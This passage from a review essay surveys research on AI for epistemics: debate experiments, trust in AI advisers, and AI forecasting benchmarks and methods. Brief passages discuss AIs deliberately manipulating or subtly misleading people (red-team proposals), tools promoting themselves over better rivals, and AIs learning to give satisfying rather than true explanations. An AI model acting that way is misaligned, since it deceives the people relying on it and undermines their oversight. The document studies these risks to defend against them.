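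The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. There it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings can't establish a general rule. They also chose tasks that a computer can mark, so they could score the judges. Nobody can mark answers to questions about geopolitical strategy that way, and those are the questions Finnveden most wants this research to help with.

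### Which arguments lead people to the truth?

Finnveden lists experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth separately from scalable oversight, although the two overlap. The results may differ between technical questions, such as whether some code contains a backdoor, and political ones, such as what would happen if the US made a certain deal with China over AI. He thinks the political questions matter more here. He likes a proposal from the researcher Tom Davidson to train AIs to manipulate people, see which techniques they use, and learn to detect those techniques.

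He thinks these experiments are more urgent than similar ones on AI. Researchers can run the AI experiments later through past-casting, where a model forecasts past events whose outcomes it hasn't seen. People may already know those outcomes, so to test whether AI advice improves their three-year forecasts, researchers have to ask the questions now and wait three years. This reason applies only to forecasts, though. For many other questions, researchers can find participants who don't know the answer, and two recent studies of AI debate did roughly that.

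In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing either two AIs argue opposite sides or one AI argue for a single side, which was correct half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a similar comparison in which people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

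| Study | Before debate | After debate | Before one adviser | After one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Debate helped in both studies and a single adviser didn't. But the single adviser was wrong half the time by design, and a real assistant would usually do better. In the second study, the debate group also started well below the 50% that random guessing would achieve and ended not far above it. In the COVID-19 study, debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15 points for people with mainstream views but only 5 points, which was not statistically significant, for sceptics. That is disappointing for anyone hoping to use debate on politically divisive questions, where sceptics are often the people one most wants to reach.

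Carro and colleagues also tested debate with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. So a method that helps people may not help AI judges.

The COVID-19 study also contains some evidence of asymmetric persuasion. When a single adviser contradicted people, 75% of those who had started with the wrong answer ended up with the right one, while 51% of those who had started with the right answer ended up with the wrong one. The second group may simply have known more, but the 24-point gap is larger than most that Jones and colleagues found.

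Another study creates a difficulty for Finnveden's norm of openness. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to decide whether to hire job candidates with advice from an AI. In the second half, participants also saw each candidate's personality score, and the researchers told them that the AI could not see it. People who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it 77.3% of the time. Those who also saw its full reasoning agreed 81.7% of the time, even though that reasoning couldn't have considered personality. Seeing the personality score improved accuracy by 18.2% in the first group and 15.0% in the second.

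Finnveden's norm may still hold despite this, because he wants openness partly so that capable institutions can check an AI's methods. An expert who checks the reasoning for errors uses it differently from a busy manager who skims it and feels reassured. But companies that show reasoning to every user shouldn't assume it helps them know when to trust the AI.

### Trust in the wrong tools

In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt describe "trust lock-in" as one of the two risks that worry them most as AI speeds up the development of epistemic tools. In trust lock-in, people's reliance on a tool that doesn't deserve it sustains itself. This could happen if somebody with an agenda presented a manipulative tool as neutral, but Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt think it more likely that a mediocre tool will arrive early, become popular, and then recommend itself over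 better rivals because that is good for its owner's business.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest how this could happen. People trusted AI advisers from the start, and lost trust only when they learned that the advice had been wrong. In one experiment, the adviser was either right or wrong about four questions in a row, then argued against a correct answer that the person felt very sure of. Among people who never learned the correct answers, the adviser that had been wrong changed 48% of minds and the one that had been right changed 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who did learn the answers, the adviser that had been wrong changed 21% of minds and the one that had been right changed 67%.

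The feedback led people to stop trusting the bad adviser. But the good adviser persuaded two-thirds of the people it advised to give up a correct answer. A good track record, such as one an AI might build in forecasting, is therefore weaker protection against an AI that chooses when to mislead.

The other risk is "epistemic misalignment", in which powerful AI tools lead people away from the truth without anyone noticing. For example, if a developer rewards an AI for philosophical explanations that people find helpful, the AI could learn to give explanations that merely feel satisfying. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt worry that people could then make enormous decisions based on false beliefs, such as handing the future to digital minds that aren't conscious or mistreating conscious ones. Using other AIs to check the answers might not help, because small errors in the checkers could grow with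 each round of training.

To counter trust lock-in, they want open tools that outsiders can audit, so that people can settle disputes about which ones are trustworthy by inspecting them. They would also like the tools to be built by organisations whose incentives match the public interest. Those that can't afford to build tools could publish evaluations of other people's, which is cheaper. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also want ways to trace where information came from, and AIs whose claims others can test and refute.

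Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt also recommend getting some good tools into use early, even though this might seem to increase the risk of the lock-in they fear. They argue that some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway, and that it would be bad if the people who worry about lock-in were the ones who held back.

They have less to offer on epistemic misalignment, and write that they "don't have a clear picture of what the solutions look like". An audit could show that a tool unfairly favours its owner, but it might not show that the tool's philosophy is wrong. They suggest studying how current tools fail, working out what it would mean for a tool to be reliable when nobody can check the answer, and looking for training methods that we have some reason to expect will lead towards the truth.

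## What has become of the forecasting projects?

Four of Finnveden's six projects are mainly about forecasting: the benchmarks, the automated questions, past-casting and the efforts inside AI companies. In the Forethought essay, he says he hopes they will lead to the first systems that forecast much better than people can alone, and that these will be in use during the high-stakes period when transformative AI arrives.

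### The system Finnveden imagines

He expects AI to learn in different ways depending on how far ahead it has to look.

Automatically generated questions about the next day's news can supply enough results to train models on directly, and the models would learn rules of thumb that nobody could put into words.

For events one to twelve months away, there are too few results for that. Developers would instead tell different systems to reason in different ways, check that they did, and see whose forecasts were most accurate. They would then teach models the reasoning that worked.

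Developers have no results to train on for forecasts more than a year ahead, so they would have to rely on people's feedback. Those people could learn from the medium-range experiments which kinds of reasoning to reward. Finnveden therefore wants the experiments to produce lessons that humans can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. Learning that some incomprehensible 100,000-word prompt gives good forecasts would not help much.

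He also suggests having a team make AIs as subtly misleading as possible about medium-range questions. If people advised by these AIs made terrible forecasts, we should assume that an AI with hidden goals could mislead us about long-range questions too.

The weakest step is from months to years, because advice that works over a few months may fail over ten years. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, tells its bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for its tournament questions, which resolve within months, but it could be badly wrong for the decade in which transformative AI arrives. Finnveden's partial remedy is past-casting, which means forecasting events that have already happened. A model trained on no data from the last 30 years could practise ten-year forecasts this way.

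A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### Have AI forecasters caught up with the best people?

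The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, so a real gap is harder to rule out.

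The benchmark has two types of question. Some come automatically from data series such as share prices, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on those by May. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi AI's system now ranked above the superforecasters on these too, and the only other AI system on the leaderboard to have done so was an anonymous entry.

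Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within weeks. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated. They normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. The company also complains that some of the supposed judgement questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are really about data.

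The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges part of this. It says it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates statistically from them, which gets less reliable over time. It also says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but that won't address the complaint about teamwork unless the superforecasters can work together.

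Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. GPT-4.5, an older model, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. The company also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI only matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. Their advantage was small, since a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of only 0.0064. Copying still matters to anyone who wants forecasts on questions that no market covers.

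Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments avoid some of these problems. Ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts and compares them with the combined forecasts of ten leading bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question in each tournament. The score is zero if the two teams did equally well and negative if the professionals did better.

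| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in summer 2026 is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but the further change by summer could easily be noise. Good Judgment's post cited Metaculus's claim that its professionals led "by a large margin" in every tournament, but that wasn't true of either tournament in 2026.

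Four of the ten professionals, scored individually, still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal contest, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that he now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake in this, but the tournament results support him. AI forecasters are now about as good as very good human teams on questions that resolve within a few months. FutureEval can't show whether the same is true over several years.

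### Can AI write and mark the questions?

By late 2025, models were good enough to write forecasting questions and check the answers, which Finnveden hadn't been sure of in 2024. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues describe a system built by their company, FutureSearch, which develops AI forecasters.

The system starts from a text, such as a news article. An AI agent searches the web and proposes up to seven rough questions, and another agent writes exact rules for deciding the answer to each. Further agents then check whether the question is worth asking and clear, and whether an AI will be able to find out what happened. The system produced 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, and 1,499 remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates. The remaining questions covered events in late 2025, such as whether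 Bulgaria would have at least eight new F-16 fighters by the end of the year.

To determine the answers, three AI agents looked up each outcome separately, and a different model resolved any disagreements. A human expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions could be settled and that the system settled about 95% correctly. Both estimates come from 100 questions that the expert checked. Three had no valid answer, and the system made four mistakes. The paper compares its estimate of 4% unusable questions with about 8% on Metaculus, but the sample is so small that the true share of unusable questions could be anywhere from 1% to 8%.

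A question with a clear answer can still be a poor test. When outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions, they accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed. The system also struggles to confirm that something obscure didn't happen. An AI that finds no report of new names on a US sanctions list may conclude that there were none instead of searching the list itself.

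Stronger models did better on the questions, as they should on a good benchmark. Given the same research, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and GPT-5 had 0.149, where lower is better. A forecaster who knew in advance that 29% of the events would happen, and answered 29% every time, would have scored about 0.21.

Bosse and colleagues also tried splitting each question into three to five smaller ones and forecasting those first. On 500 questions, this improved Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.141 to 0.132. They call the improvement significant in the paper's summary, but the margins of error overlap, and splitting helped in 94.4% of statistical resamples, just short of the usual 95%. The agents also researched the smaller questions two days later than the main ones, which may have helped a little. Even if the whole improvement came from splitting, it is smaller than the gain from replacing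 GPT-5 with a newer model. This fits Finnveden's suspicion that fixed forecasting steps matter less than better models.

The study used the questions only to test models. Finnveden also wants to train models on them, and in training a few wrong answers may matter less than a consistent bias. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a question asks whether a big institution will carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer is almost always no. A model trained on such questions could learn to answer no about every announced plan, which would work well for three-month forecasts but badly for ten-year ones.

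### Testing forecasters on the past

Past-casting avoids the wait for results, but it works only if the forecaster hasn't seen them. Finnveden found this "surprisingly annoying" to arrange. A news article from 2019 may have been updated in 2021, and the web page may show only the first date. He suggests dating a text by looking for it in old copies of the web, reading its metadata, or having an AI guess its age, and then comparing the methods. Danny Halawi and colleagues solved the problem in 2024 by using only a few websites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web.

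The dating doesn't have to be perfect, because dating an article too late does little harm. Suppose a model has to forecast the 2016 US election. If someone wrongly dates a 2015 article to 2017, the model loses one article. Dating a 2017 article to 2015 is worse, because the article may mention President Trump and give away the answer. Finnveden thinks even this may be harmless when the article is very hard to recognise as new, since it then probably reveals little about later events.

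A model can also look like a better forecaster just because its training ended later and it is better informed. FutureSearch tested models on questions from spring 2026 and found no sign, in a sample of Claude Opus 5's searches, that the model knew the outcomes. But its training had ended closer to the dates in question than some other models' had, so it may have known better what to search for.

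The surest way to keep later events from a model is to train it only on older text. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) did this with a series of models a few months before Finnveden's essay. DatedGPT is a more recent family of models, each trained on text up to a different year. Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, learned from text published before 1931. Some knowledge of later events still leaked into it, which can happen, for example, when a scan of an old book includes a modern introduction.

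Training a separate model for every year is expensive, so Finnveden proposed training one model on all its data in date order and saving copies along the way. Each copy would be trained only on data up to a certain date. He wasn't sure whether this would make the model worse. The method might even improve it, because a model whose training data keeps moving to later dates can't rely as much on what it has memorized. He wanted small trials early, since a company won't risk an expensive model on an untested method and has to decide before training begins.

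In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) ran something like the small trials Finnveden asked for. They invented 25,000 people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024, and trained small models on the records in either date order or random order. The models trained in date order were accurate on the latest facts but forgot earlier ones. They also needed 27% to 58% fewer steps than the others to learn a new fact.

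The study partly answers another of Finnveden's questions, about what happens when a model goes through its data several times. The model trained in date order learned and forgot each period again on every pass. Repeated passes also create a more basic problem for past-casting, because a copy saved during the second pass has already been trained on data from every period.

Forgetting may be fixable. When Zhao and Zhu shuffled the older records and left the recent ones in date order, the model retained older facts and still learned new ones quickly. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey of AI search methods, describes a similar remedy that keeps the data in date order but mixes in examples from earlier periods. This suits past-casting because repeating old material can't reveal later events.

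Neither source shows whether a large model trained in date order would be as capable as an ordinary one, which is Finnveden's main question. The models Zhao and Zhu trained from scratch had at most 682 million parameters, and the tests measured recall of facts, not forecasting.

### Who uses AI forecasts?

Finnveden calls demonstrations an indirect strategy, as opposed to direct work on AI's epistemic capabilities or the norms around them. Besides attracting investment, a good forecasting demonstration could put more pressure on AI companies to be open about an advantage that others lack. It would also give people a longer record by which to judge AI forecasters. Even a small organisation that AI companies will later overtake could produce one, since the demonstration would already have served its purpose.

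Human forecasting never caught on widely, which is a reason to doubt that AI forecasting will. Finnveden guesses that forecasting methods are useful, but not so useful that an outsider who uses them can easily outcompete an experienced professional who doesn't, so professions had little reason to change quickly. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, because developers already measure AI with numbers and because AI will eventually have so many other advantages over human experts that people will have strong incentives to use it.

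The incentives to use AI forecasts have appeared first in trading. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them. But traders who succeed are more likely to talk about their results than traders who fail, so these stories are better evidence of demand for AI forecasts than of their quality.

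AI forecasting has some use outside finance. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the forecasts and reasoning of three companies' AI systems alongside those of human experts. Open Philanthropy was already paying FutureSearch to develop forecasting tests in 2024, and under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it supported the work on automated questions.

Finnveden wants forecasting teams inside AI companies partly because tools improve through contact with the people who need them. He also thinks that if outside projects can no longer compete with the companies' own models, someone inside will need to have been working on epistemics already. He would accept an outside group that consults the companies closely. His main worry in 2024 was that the technology wasn't good enough to be useful, or would need a lot of tedious work that wouldn't carry over to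 later models.

The first part of that worry is largely out of date for short-range questions. Google DeepMind and xAI have both submitted systems to ForecastBench, so people at both companies are clearly working on forecasting. We can't tell from this whether anyone at either company consults a forecast before deciding, say, whether to release a model.

Governments may be harder to win over, as Finnveden suspected. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), Alexander writes that it is hard to convince politicians to take forecasts seriously. He expects people in AI safety to be much more willing, and thinks good AI forecasts could quickly inform their grants and policy work.

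### Which forecasts are still unproven?

Alexander thinks AI now equals or beats the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. He thinks the remaining problem is to find out how much worse it does on other types of question, and the types he lists matter a great deal for Finnveden's purposes.

Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had probably improved but were still behind top superforecasters. A new test was due within months.

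Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a policy would cause. Suppose the US and China are more likely to sign a deal over AI when relations are already improving. An AI could then correctly forecast less conflict after a deal even if the deal itself would do nothing to reduce it.

One possible solution, which Alexander describes, is to make a separate forecast for every combination of other factors that might matter. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI. This corrects only for factors that somebody has thought to include. Because nobody can rerun history to check the answer, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. That should show whether AI systems can tell causes from coincidences in a game, though international politics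 is harder.

The third doubtful area is progress in AI itself. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it then did. Repeated mistakes in the same direction are harder to put down to bad luck than a single miss, though Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem. If AI forecasters share this bias, the AI safety groups most willing to listen to them will think they have more time than they do.
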